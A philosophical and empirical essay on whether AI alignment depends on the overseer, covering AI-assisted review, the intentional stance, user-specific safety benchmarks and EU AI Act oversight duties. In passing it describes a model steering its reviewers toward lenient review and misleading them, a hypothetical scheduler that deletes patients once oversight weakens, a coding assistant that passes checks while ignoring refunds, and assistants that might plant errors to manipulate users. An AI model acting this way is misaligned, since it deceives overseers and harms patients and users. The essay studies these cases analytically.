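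Eventually, an argument for a system's safety might depend on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns that an AI found in more data than anyone could read. Such an argument could be sound, but if it contained an error, a human reviewer couldn't find it. In physics, experiments eventually correct many such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until later work forced them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that safety researchers may not get this chance, because people could release a dangerous system before anyone discovered the mistake in the argument for its safety.

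### Who oversees the assistants?

Many proposals for overseeing more capable systems give the overseer AI assistants. Since an overseer can be a group, we could count the assistants as part of the overseer. The person and the assistants would then form a new pair with the original system. On a relational account, the system could count as aligned for this overseer even if no unaided person could understand it. Or we could count the assistants as part of what the person has to oversee, which would give the person more to understand.

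The second way of counting is hard to avoid, because assistants make mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites studies in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes reported flaws that didn't exist. Greenblatt used separate copies of a model to review its work, and they usually gave a fair picture in simple cases. But when the working model chose the reviewer's instructions, it sometimes asked for a less critical review. Misleading reports also persuaded some reviewers, occasionally even when he had told them to look for exactly the kind of cheating that had taken place. With targeted measures, he solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. He thinks a general-purpose solution that didn't use his judgement of what tended to go wrong would have worked less well.

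More reviewers help only if they miss different things. If three reviewers each independently miss a flaw 20% of the time, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three could miss it 20% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same concern about AI research. Ten papers that each suggest a system is safe provide much weaker evidence if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption. Dividing the question among more assistants doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to judge how the answers fit together.

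*What Success Might Look Like* imagines a chief executive who controls an AI whose research she can't understand. Her AI assistant explains the decisions she has to make in terms she can follow, and AIs from another company check its work. A human official also questions the assistant, but he couldn't catch it if it meant to deceive him, so the arrangement relies on other AIs to do that. The essay assumes people have already solved the technical problems. Even so, the executive has no detailed mental model of the AI, but she can understand the arrangement, including which AIs check which others and what each has to explain to her.

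In Christiano's terms, the executive and her assistants are A, the AI is C, and the judge is whoever decides to trust the arrangement. The judge needs good grounds for trusting A, but doesn't need to know what C knows. The company's engineers might have those grounds when a customer doesn't, so using assistants again raises the question of whose perspective counts.

Relying on AI assistants for oversight may also lead to a regress for the constitutive thesis. An overseer can understand a system through assistants only if the assistants are honest and competent. If their honesty partly consists in someone's ability to model them, that person may need further assistants, and so on. If their honesty is instead a fact about the assistants alone, the relational account relies on the kind of fact it was meant to replace.

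A defender could try to stop the regress at assistants whose work a person can check unaided. If an assistant picks out a line in a contract, a person can read that line without knowing why the assistant chose it. This helps with the flaws that assistants report, but not with those they leave out. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far people can break hard judgements in safety research into easier ones. They suggest studying this with tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. Researchers could give the non-experts different kinds of AI help and see how close their verdicts come to the experts'.

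## Is a system aligned or misaligned even if nobody can tell?

An overseer who relies on AI assistants hopes they are honest, and would still hope so if nobody could ever confirm it. This hope makes sense only if an assistant can be honest without anyone knowing. Defenders of the model-level account say that a model can likewise be aligned without anyone knowing.

### What changes when the overseer changes

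Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule operations, and the person who oversees it retires. Her replacement understands the system much less well. The system hasn't been modified, so its aims are the same as before, but nobody at the hospital now knows much about them, and more of the system's mistakes will probably go uncaught. Someone who holds the model-level account can describe both changes as worse oversight without saying that the system has become less aligned.

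The system might still behave differently on Monday. Suppose it aims to make the waiting list look short, and has held back from deleting patients from it because the first overseer would have noticed. Under the new overseer, it starts deleting them. On a relational account, the system could count as aligned on Friday and misaligned on Monday, but this would obscure that it had the same aim all along and was waiting for an opportunity. The first overseer would have been wrong to feel safe recommending it to another hospital.

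A second argument is that alignment seems to be something people can discover. Imagine that engineers invent a reliable way to read a system's aims and try it on two systems that nobody had been able to understand. They learn that one has been helping its users as well as it could and the other has been working against them. It seems natural to say that the engineers found out which system had been aligned. The constitutive thesis implies instead that neither system was aligned before the invention, and that the invention helped to make the first one aligned. But the engineers would keep the first system and retrain or scrap the second because of a difference that existed before they could detect it.

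A comparison from an online argument about AI safety standards separates whether something is safe from whether people have good reason to rely on it. If nobody had ever written the safety standard that a metal rod in a car meets, the rod would hold the same load and the car would be just as safe. But using the rod would be much less sensible, because nobody would have good grounds for expecting it to hold. A defender of the model-level account can therefore agree that people shouldn't rely on a system they can't check, but deny that their inability to check it makes it misaligned.

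Whether a rod is safe also depends on circumstances such as its load and temperature, but not on anyone's understanding of it. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because what it means for an AI system to have an aim is much less clear than what it means for a rod to bear a load. The model-level account works only if aims are enough like strength that a system can have them regardless of anyone's understanding.

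### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Relational accounts emphasise the overseer's ability to model a system, which is mainly useful for predicting what the system will do. Predictability is not sufficient for alignment, since a car that always crashes is predictable. It isn't sufficient even when the overseer can use it to prevent the harm. Suppose a pharmacy's ordering system doubles every tenth order because its maker earns a commission. A pharmacist who works this out can predict and cancel every doubled order, but the system still places orders meant to profit its maker at her expense.

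It is harder to say whether predictability is necessary. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) considers a weak chess player facing the former world champion Garry Kasparov. If the weak player could predict all of Kasparov's moves, he could play at least as well by making those moves himself. He can't predict the moves, but he can predict that Kasparov will win.

Yudkowsky then introduces a second opponent, a computer. In every position, the weak player estimates how likely Kasparov would be to make each legal move, and the computer picks a move at random using those probabilities. The weak player finds the two opponents equally hard to predict, since his estimates are the same for both. Yet he expects to lose to Kasparov and beat the computer. Suppose that in each position his estimates give a total probability of 10% to moves that are really blunders. Over 40 moves, the computer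 will blunder at least once about 98.5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴⁰), while Kasparov will seldom blunder. A surprising move from Kasparov is also bad news for the weak player, because Kasparov has probably seen something he missed, whereas a surprising move from the computer is good news.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, names this state of mind after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An editor had rejected Vinge's story about a superhumanly intelligent person, saying that nobody could write it. The entry's main example is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, because they had made it play better than they could, but they still knew that it would try to win. As a chess program improves, people become less sure of its next move but more sure of the result. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability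 as an impossibility result for AI safety, but the chess example shows how much an observer can still know. The uncertainty also disappears in games as simple as noughts and crosses, where a person may already know the best moves.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) explains how such predictions are possible. A visitor to a strange city gets a lift to the airport from a friend who lives there. The visitor can't predict which way the car will turn at each junction but is confident of reaching the airport, because they believe the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. A comment on the essay compares the friend to a thermostat set to 20°C. Predicting when the heating will come on requires knowing about the weather and the number of people in the room, but the temperature is easy to predict because the thermostat adjusts the heating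 to keep it near 20°C.

On the model-level account, the prediction succeeds because the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight and can get to the airport. The friend would be just as likely to arrive on time if the visitor had slept through the whole journey.

### What would an overseer have to predict?

A relational account can't reasonably require overseers to predict single actions. If it did, a system that found better moves than its overseer could never be aligned with them, and a surgeon could never be on the side of a patient who couldn't predict each step of the operation. The account has to be about something else, most obviously the outcomes the overseer cares about.

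But someone can predict that a system will reach its goal without predicting everything it will do to the world on the way. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* makes this point about superintelligent systems, whose success might be easy to foresee even when their side effects are not. The visitor's prediction that the friend will reach the airport would be correct even if the friend drove through a crowded market to get there. The predicted outcomes must therefore include everything the overseer would mind, which few people could fully list in advance.

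Limits on action can cover some of what the list leaves out. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine everything a powerful chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't knock the board over. The visitor can be confident that the friend will stay on the road without knowing which roads. The novice's confidence is easy to justify, however, because a chess program has no arm. An AI agent that can send messages and spend money has many more ways to act, so its overseer would need either reliable barriers or good reason to believe that it would respect the limits.

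The most defensible relational account would then say that a system is aligned with overseers who can foresee that it will produce the outcomes they care about and stay within limits they accept. On this account, alignment depends less on the overseer's expertise than one might expect. A grandmaster can predict Kasparov's moves better than a novice can, but both know that Kasparov would beat the novice. A lifelong resident of the city is hardly more certain of reaching the airport than the visitor is. When two overseers do differ in what they can foresee, one often knows more about the system's aims, competence and limits, and can usually tell the other.

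A mathematical argument suggests that even a limit on a model's mistakes may be hard to predict. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, ask whether a user can tell in advance how many mistakes a language model will make when responding to a request that its developers have restricted. They count any departure from the safest response the model could give as a mistake, and they compare the model to a learner trying to identify that response from a set of candidates. The relevant quantity is Littlestone's dimension, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force even the best learner to make. If there are eight candidates, and each yes-or-no question can split the remaining ones in half, the dimension is 3, because each mistake eliminates half of them and only one is left after three mistakes.

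Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved that no fast algorithm can approximate this number for large sets, given a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that people who can only send the model prompts, and who don't know the full set of safe responses, cannot efficiently predict how many mistakes it will make. They call this limit "safety symmetry" because it applies to responsible and malicious users alike. They think it helps overall, because attackers can't count on an attack working, while responsible users still benefit from the model's safety training. Someone who already knows the safe answer can predict more. When Spelda and Stritecky gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash a document containing the answer they wanted, they correctly predicted how each model's response would begin.

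The argument shows that it can be good for some people, such as attackers, to be unable to predict a system. A relational account can accommodate this, because an attacker is not the overseer. But the result is little evidence about whether an overseer can predict that a model will stay within acceptable limits. A model can depart from the wording of the preferred response and still give a safe one, as GPT-4o did in one of the researchers' tests. So a user could correctly expect a refusal with no idea how many such departures to expect. The proof also concerns sets of responses in general, including the most difficult ones, and a particular model's set might be easier.

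### Do a system's goals depend on an interpreter?

The model-level account has so far relied on the assumption that a system has aims in the way a rod has strength. A defender of a relational account can challenge this by pointing out that the visitor predicted the journey by treating the friend as someone who wanted to reach the airport. Perhaps all it means for a machine to have a goal is that people can usefully treat it as having one.

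The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this idea. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do:

- The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. A cook uses it to predict what will happen to a pot left on the stove.
- The design stance assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended. People use it to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.
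- The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

The intentional stance works on people, most animals and chess computers. A player can predict that the computer won't take a knight because it "knows" it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett even recalls an electrician who, when explaining how to protect a water pump, said that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best. Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, summarise the view as, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed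 agent.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. Describing a system as a "device" means giving a rule from inputs to outputs, and describing it as an "agent" means giving a goal it pursues. A stone's fall is easier to describe by a rule, because a goal of reaching the ground wouldn't explain its parabolic path. The network that chooses moves for AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is easier to describe by a goal, because its rule is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

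If M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the probability that the device descriptions give to it, then with no initial preference for either,

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. One such device follows the walls. In the agent descriptions, the triangle headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The test classified some paths as an agent's and others as a device's. It also identified an agent that switched from one balloon to another, as long as it didn't switch often.

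The answer depends on the observer's prior beliefs. Suppose the agent descriptions give a path a probability of 2% and the device descriptions give it 0.5%. An observer who considers both equally likely at first will be 80% sure that the triangle is an agent. Another observer, who thinks that most such triangles are wall-followers and starts with only a 10% chance of an agent, will reach 31%. If both see two more equally informative paths, they will reach about 98% and 88%. Observers who consider the same descriptions tend to agree eventually, so this kind of relativity comes mostly from too little evidence.

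### When all the evidence is in

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) find a kind of uncertainty that evidence about behaviour cannot remove. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist looks for combinations of an environment and a goal for which this behaviour would be the best possible. Each combination is a permissible interpretation, in which the system believes it is in that environment and is pursuing that goal. The environment doesn't have to be the real one, since a system can have false beliefs.

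McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, and most have many. Some are trivial because the goal is achieved whatever the system does, so every behaviour is equally good. They also prove that a system's behaviour is uniquely the best for some combination exactly when the behaviour is deterministic, meaning that it involves no chance. A deterministic system can be interpreted as believing that it will fail forever unless it behaves exactly as it does. A random system's behaviour can't be uniquely the best, because it mixes deterministic behaviours that would each do equally well. In their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, they therefore question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose.

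The coding assistant that ignored refunds illustrates why this is a serious problem for the model-level account. On one interpretation, its goal is to produce correct balances, and it has an unshakeable belief that code is correct whenever it passes the supplied checks. On another, its goal is only to pass the checks. Either way, it would write the same code in every circumstance, but it is intent-aligned only on the first interpretation. If goals are only an optional way to describe behaviour, there may be no fact about which interpretation is right.

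One answer is that some interpretations are better than others. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't rank interpretations, and they doubt that the trivial ones are ever much use for explaining a real system. Orseau and colleagues suggest ranking descriptions by giving shorter ones more weight. A list of everything a Go program does, presented as its goal, would be as long as a mechanical description, so "it wants to win" would get much more weight. But the two interpretations of the coding assistant are similar in length, so simplicity gives at most a weak reason to choose between them.

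Another answer is to look inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require an interpretation to match a system's internal states to beliefs that change consistently as new information arrives. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything relevant to its choice. This approach might favour one interpretation of the coding assistant if, for example, one internal state tracked whether balances were correct and another tracked whether the checks passed. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the pair of system and decision problem an agent. Agency is then a relation between the system and a problem, and replacing the engineer with the beginner changes neither.

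### Patterns that only some people can see

Dennett didn't conclude that goals exist only in an observer's interpretation. In *True Believers* he calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", although people can discern it only by using the intentional stance. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains how both could be true. He considers pictures made of 900 black or white dots, which show five black bars on a white background with some of the dots changed at random. Describing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, it is much shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions, since ten bits are enough to identify any one dot. When there are too many exceptions, the list becomes so long that mentioning the bars saves nothing.

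Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Anyone who looks at a dot picture of bars will see the bars, even if a few dots are wrong. If someone converted the same dots into a string of letters and digits, hardly anybody would notice the pattern, but it would still be there. Noticing a pattern can also depend on knowledge. Chess experts can memorise a position from a real game at a glance because they see how the pieces work together. A novice finds the same position as hard to remember as a random one.

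An observer can even predict something perfectly and miss its goal. In mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is on or off, and a simple rule determines what every cell will do next. In principle, an enormous arrangement of cells could play chess against itself. Someone who applied the rule to each cell would predict every change correctly but might have no idea that a game was taking place. Someone who recognised the game could guess what would happen next with far less work, by looking for a good move. The weak player has the opposite problem, knowing Kasparov's goal but being unable to predict his moves, so predicting a system and knowing what it is trying to do are different abilities.

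Millhouse (2021) proposes a more strongly realist test, in which a system has a pattern only if a short program can translate its physical states into that pattern. This would rule out interpretations in which the interpreter supplies the pattern. For example, someone with a long enough codebook could read a game of chess into the vibrations of a stone, but only because the codebook already contained the game.

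On either view, a novice who can't see what an AI system is aiming at would be wrong to infer that it has no aim, just as the novice at the chessboard would be. The intentional stance therefore supports the model-level account on the main point here. Goals may exist only as patterns that an interpreter could find, but they don't depend on whether the current overseer has found them.

### Would alignment vary from one overseer to another?

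Dennett allows two people to see different patterns in the same data without either being wrong. One uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while the other uses a more complicated pattern with fewer. Both can get rich betting on what comes next if they allow for their errors. Similarly, one overseer might predict a chatbot by assuming that it wants to help, and be wrong in 10% of cases. Another might assume that it wants approval and helps only when someone can check its work, and be wrong in 5%. The chatbot seems aligned on the first interpretation and misaligned on the second.

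But which interpretation we choose doesn't have to depend on which overseer we choose. The second overseer could explain the more complicated pattern to the first, who might then notice that many of the unexplained 10% were cases where nobody could check the work. The overseers could also test the two interpretations, since they lead to different predictions about what the chatbot would do if checking became easier. The first overseer's pattern is real and may be good enough for everyday use, but it is a poor guide to whether the chatbot can be trusted unsupervised.

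A defender of a relational account could go further than Dennett and hold that goals exist only in an observer's interpretation, a position Dennett attributes to Richard Rorty. Alignment would then vary from person to person. A novice who mistook sabotage for help would have an aligned system, while an expert who recognised the sabotage would not. Relational accounts say the opposite about experts and novices. These accounts need some overseers to model a system better than others do, so there has to be something for a good model to get right. A defender could reply that a good model has to be right only about the system's behaviour. That position is coherent, but the claim that goals depend on an interpreter no longer supports it.

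The coding assistant remains the hardest case. If its behaviour and internal workings fit both interpretations equally well, there may be no fact about whether its goal is to produce correct balances or only to pass the checks. Whether it is intent-aligned would then be indeterminate for both the engineer and the beginner, even though only the engineer noticed the missing refunds.

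## Can a model be judged without knowing its users?

Developers usually test a model before they know who will use it. Even if the model has the same aims with every user, these tests may not predict well what happens when particular people start relying on it. Some researchers go further and say it rarely makes sense to call a model safe or unsafe by itself.

### Is safety a property of models?

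The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended this view in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety are meaningful only in a specified context. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening harmful files or websites. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. Nothing in the text is malicious, and the model that writes it never sees the attachment. The model could avoid helping phishers only by refusing to write emails, which would make it useless for honest marketing.

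Disinformation raises the same problem. Someone could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model. Email scanners, for instance, work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. A company that runs a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account and judge the user's purpose much better than it could from any single request.

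Narayanan and Kapoor mean their argument to apply mainly to misuse, and less strongly to failures such as bias and accidents. They also allow exceptions. For example, sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them.

Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and sometimes on the wider system or its context. He objects to blanket statements that exclude either. This is compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say, since they don't think aligning models is useless. A car's stopping distance depends on the road and the driver, but better brakes are still worthwhile. The two sides disagree mostly about how much protection to expect from changes to the model.

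The phishing argument also depends on the model seeing only the email. An agent that both wrote the email and built the fake login page would have much better evidence of fraud, though a careful criminal could split the work between systems.

This gives the relational accounts little support. A phisher may understand the model perfectly, and the model may be trying to do exactly what the phisher wants, which would make it intent-aligned with the phisher. The problem is the model's lack of information about its user, whereas the relational accounts are about users who know too little about the model. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the cases that would help those accounts most, treating overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice as a separate problem for which studying models makes sense. But in the *Nature Medicine* trial, models that did well alone were little help to the public.

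### Four levels of evidence

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, accept that tests of models are useful but want people to be clearer about what they establish. They distinguish four levels at which someone could claim that a system is aligned:

- Model level: what training has done to the model itself.
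- Response level: the quality of its answers to fixed inputs, such as whether they are true.
- Interaction level: how it takes part in a conversation, such as whether it asks about an unclear request.
- Deployment level: how the whole system works inside an organisation, with its rules and its arrangements for oversight.

They write the behaviour of a system in use as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model and S is the scaffolding around it, meaning its standing instructions, memory, tools and interface. C is the context, which includes the users, the task and the oversight. Suppose two clinics use the same model. One passes each question straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone gives the same result for both clinics, although a patient who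 asks about a drug interaction will get different treatment from each.

The formula shows that M doesn't determine B by itself, just as a room's width doesn't determine its floor area, but it doesn't show how much S and C matter in practice. If a model refused a certain request under every scaffold and from every user, testing that request in one setting would be enough. We need experiments to find out whether any model behaves this way.

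Vishwarupe and colleagues examined eleven benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models, to find out what they measure. The benchmarks included TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. One of the eleven, JudgeBench, tests AI judges and served as a control. Two trained coders scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on whether it measured each of eight features of interaction.

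No benchmark measured verification support, meaning whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by citing evidence or admitting uncertainty. Only τ-bench measured, even partly, how far the user can steer how the model works. It tests agents that must follow a company's policies while dealing with customers. Five benchmarks added later, including HELM and SafetyBench, all had the same gaps.

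Four of the original eleven benchmarks focused on interaction, but they covered different parts of it. CURATe, for instance, tests whether a model remembers facts about a user that affect their safety, while Rifts tests whether it asks for clarification. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations but doesn't focus on interaction, because it grades only the model's final response.

The coders agreed on 120 of their 128 scores. In one disagreement, a coder wanted to give HELM partial credit for verification support because it included measures of explanation. The final score was 0 because those measures were for researchers, not users. Partial credit would still have left fifteen zeros out of sixteen, so the overall result would hardly have changed.

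The audit's choice of benchmarks matters more. Several, such as MMLU-Pro, were designed to test knowledge or reasoning, not to study users. Other researchers do measure whether people can check a model's work, as Chanda and colleagues did when they showed physicians CORA's citations. The audit is good evidence that the popular benchmarks leave this out, but not that the whole field does.

### The same scaffold with three models

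Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested how much scaffolding changes a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out something important. One set of instructions was plain, the second told the model to ask for missing details first, the third told it to propose a plan and wait for approval, and the fourth told it to state its confidence, its assumptions and some ways to check the answer.

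Two coders who didn't know which instructions the model had received scored the transcripts from 0 to 2. The table gives the average scores for verification support on the twelve incomplete questions.

| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Help the user check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

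With the instructions designed for this purpose, Claude got full marks on all twelve questions, while GPT-4o's average didn't change. Llama did best with plain instructions, but there were so few transcripts that the differences between its scores could be due to chance.

The experiment doesn't establish why the models differed. The most likely explanation is that their training taught them to give different weight to a developer's standing instructions. Claude also responded strongly when told to propose a plan, and its score for letting the user steer rose from 0 to 1.50. GPT-4o, a much older model, hardly responded to any of the instructions. Llama's results are harder to explain, because a model that ignored its instructions should have scored about the same each time. The extra instructions may have displaced warnings it would otherwise have given.

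GPT-4o can help users check an answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example conversation, separate from the test, in which someone taking the blood-pressure drug lisinopril asks about adding potassium. GPT-4o rates its confidence as moderate, lists its assumptions and recommends a blood test that would check them. Its low scores in the test may therefore be partly due to the wording of the instructions or strict scoring. Repeating the test with several wordings would help distinguish these effects from a real difference between the models.

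Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a scaffold that works with one model will work with another. A model may also do better in use than it does in a test with plain instructions. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that evidence at one level is "only an upper bound" for claims at higher levels. If they mean that a system in use can't do better than tests of its model suggest, Claude's improvement from 0.42 to 2.00 is a counterexample.

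They recommend that researchers replace "model M is aligned" with a statement of how M scored on particular measures, with a particular scaffold and context. This is like specifying H in Aligned(A, H). Once the other terms are fixed, researchers can compare models fairly, and readers can see what the comparison leaves out.

Their own experiment varied the model and the scaffold but left out the user. The coders judged whether an answer offered help with checking, not whether anyone could use that help. A high score might not protect people, since CORA's citations may have misled even physicians.

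### The same answer for different users

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) varies the user. Its benchmark, U-SafeBench, is built from requests that are harmless from most people but risky from some. Someone may ask how long a person can go without food out of ordinary curiosity, but the answer could harm someone with an eating disorder. An agent that can shop online might safely order beer for most customers but not for someone with alcohol use disorder.

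The benchmark has 157 user profiles, each describing a medical condition or a criminal record, and 1,507 requests that would be risky from someone with the matching profile. The model receives the profile along with the request, and its safety score is the percentage of these requests it refuses. To check that models don't just refuse everything, In and colleagues also gave them 429 requests with the profile replaced by an ordinary one, such as a healthy man with no criminal record. A model's helpfulness score is the percentage of those it fulfils.

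The 18 models averaged 18.6% on safety and 81.6% on helpfulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the safest, at 63.8%. Models refused about 43% of requests that might assist a crime but only 10% of those that endangered physical health. The three models built as filters to detect harmful content scored below 6%, presumably because the requests looked innocent.

When In and colleagues asked each model to list what it should avoid with a particular user, then gave it the request along with its own list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety score rose to 83.5% and it became slightly more helpful. But the average for the fifteen models other than the filters rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%.

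All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scoring also has a flaw that would affect newer models. A model that refused every request from anyone with an illness or a conviction, and fulfilled all others, would apparently get full marks for both safety and helpfulness. Yet it would treat many people badly, such as someone with an arson conviction who wants to light a campfire, or a pregnant woman buying beer for her guests. The benchmark counts refusal as the only safe response, although a careful answer or a question would often be better.

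Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, graded the advice models gave instead of counting refusals. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance, such as how to manage debt. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to for help.

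An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on the likelihood and severity of any harm and how well the answer guarded against it. It rated each answer once for a generic user and again for a particular client. For the generic user, the answers averaged about 5, which counts as safe. They scored 5 or 6 for clients with low vulnerability but about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable ones. For moderately vulnerable clients, health advice scored about a point lower than it did for the generic user, and financial advice scored about the same.

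The models had answered without knowing anything about the client. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. The score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the answers received when judged without a profile. Scores did not differ significantly between questions with the facts that professionals considered most relevant and questions with the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were very similar, so the remaining gap probably isn't explained by users failing to mention the right facts. However, people may mention less in a real conversation than they say they would.

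No human experts checked the judge's ratings. A judge given details of a client's poverty and illness might score the advice lower out of general caution, even if the advice suits that client. The direction of the result is believable, but the true gap could be larger or smaller than two points.

Both studies give good reason not to judge a model's advice by its effects on an average person. But they vary people's circumstances much more than their understanding of the model. The guidelines for the client profiles included technical literacy only as one of many sources of vulnerability, so its effect can't be separated from those of the others. A test of the relational accounts would need two clients with the same health, income and wishes, only one of whom knew where the model tended to make mistakes.

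### Judging the whole interaction

A user's understanding also changes with use. A developer may rely on a coding assistant at first, become more careful after a few bad suggestions, and relax again when it seems dependable. Valerie Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, use this example to argue that alignment should be judged over the whole course of an interaction. Ordinary training rewards a model for each answer separately. They propose that developers maximise

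E[Σ r(x_t, h_t, a_t; history)]

where x_t is the situation at step t, h_t is what the person does, a_t is what the AI does, and r is the value of the result, given everything that has happened so far. What each party does can depend on things the other can't see, including their expertise and their mental models. An assistant that helps a user form a better mental model can therefore score well even if its answers are less pleasing at the time.

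Suppose a beginner completes ten tasks with an assistant, and the code for one of them contains a fault. A confident answer is worth 1 point to the beginner at the time, and a cautious answer that lists things to check is worth 0.8. If each answer is scored separately, the confident assistant gets 10 points and the cautious one gets 8. But the beginner stops checking the confident assistant's code and misses the fault, which loses 5 points, while the cautious assistant's warnings lead the beginner to find it. The confident assistant's total for the whole interaction is therefore 5 points, compared with 8 for the cautious one.

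With an engineer who would have found the fault anyway, the confident assistant still scores 10 and the cautious one 8. The confident assistant is therefore better for the engineer but worse for the beginner, although both users want working code. This proposal comes closest to the relational accounts of the evaluation proposals discussed here, because the user's understanding directly affects the score. A developer could still give each assistant a single score by averaging over its expected users, or build an assistant that adapts to each user.

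Valerie Chen and colleagues also define complementarity as a person and an AI achieving more together than either could alone. The physicians and CORA did not achieve this, because CORA alone would have done better. Some researchers see such failures as a problem with how people organise work, not with alignment. Valerie Chen and colleagues reply that a model's behaviour affects when people check its work and what they delegate to it, so training has to account for this.

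Their proposal draws on a workshop with 70 researchers in September 2025, and they haven't yet tested it by training a model. They acknowledge that it could encourage manipulation. An assistant rewarded for long-term results might plant small errors to keep the beginner alert, or exaggerate its doubts. The formula would reward these tactics if they worked, unless r also included a penalty for deception. The formula scores results, so it doesn't measure intent alignment.

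### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act addresses what overseers understand about high-risk AI systems, which include AI used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to enable overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine without thinking. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them.

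These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. For systems built into products, such as medical devices, the trade association Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028. The amendment didn't change the wording on overseers' competence in Article 26, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms.

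It did soften a more general duty. Companies that provide or use AI must still take steps to improve their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to the learning platform KI-Campus in *EU AI Act* (2026). Neither duty covers someone who asks a chatbot about a headache at home.

The hospital whose experienced overseer retired shows how far the law treats safe use as a matter of the pair. If its scheduling system counts as high-risk and the rules are in force, the hospital is breaking the law if the new overseer lacks the necessary competence, even though the system is the same and its provider has nothing to change. The competence required presumably depends on the system, since overseeing one that clearly explains its schedules takes less skill than overseeing one that doesn't.

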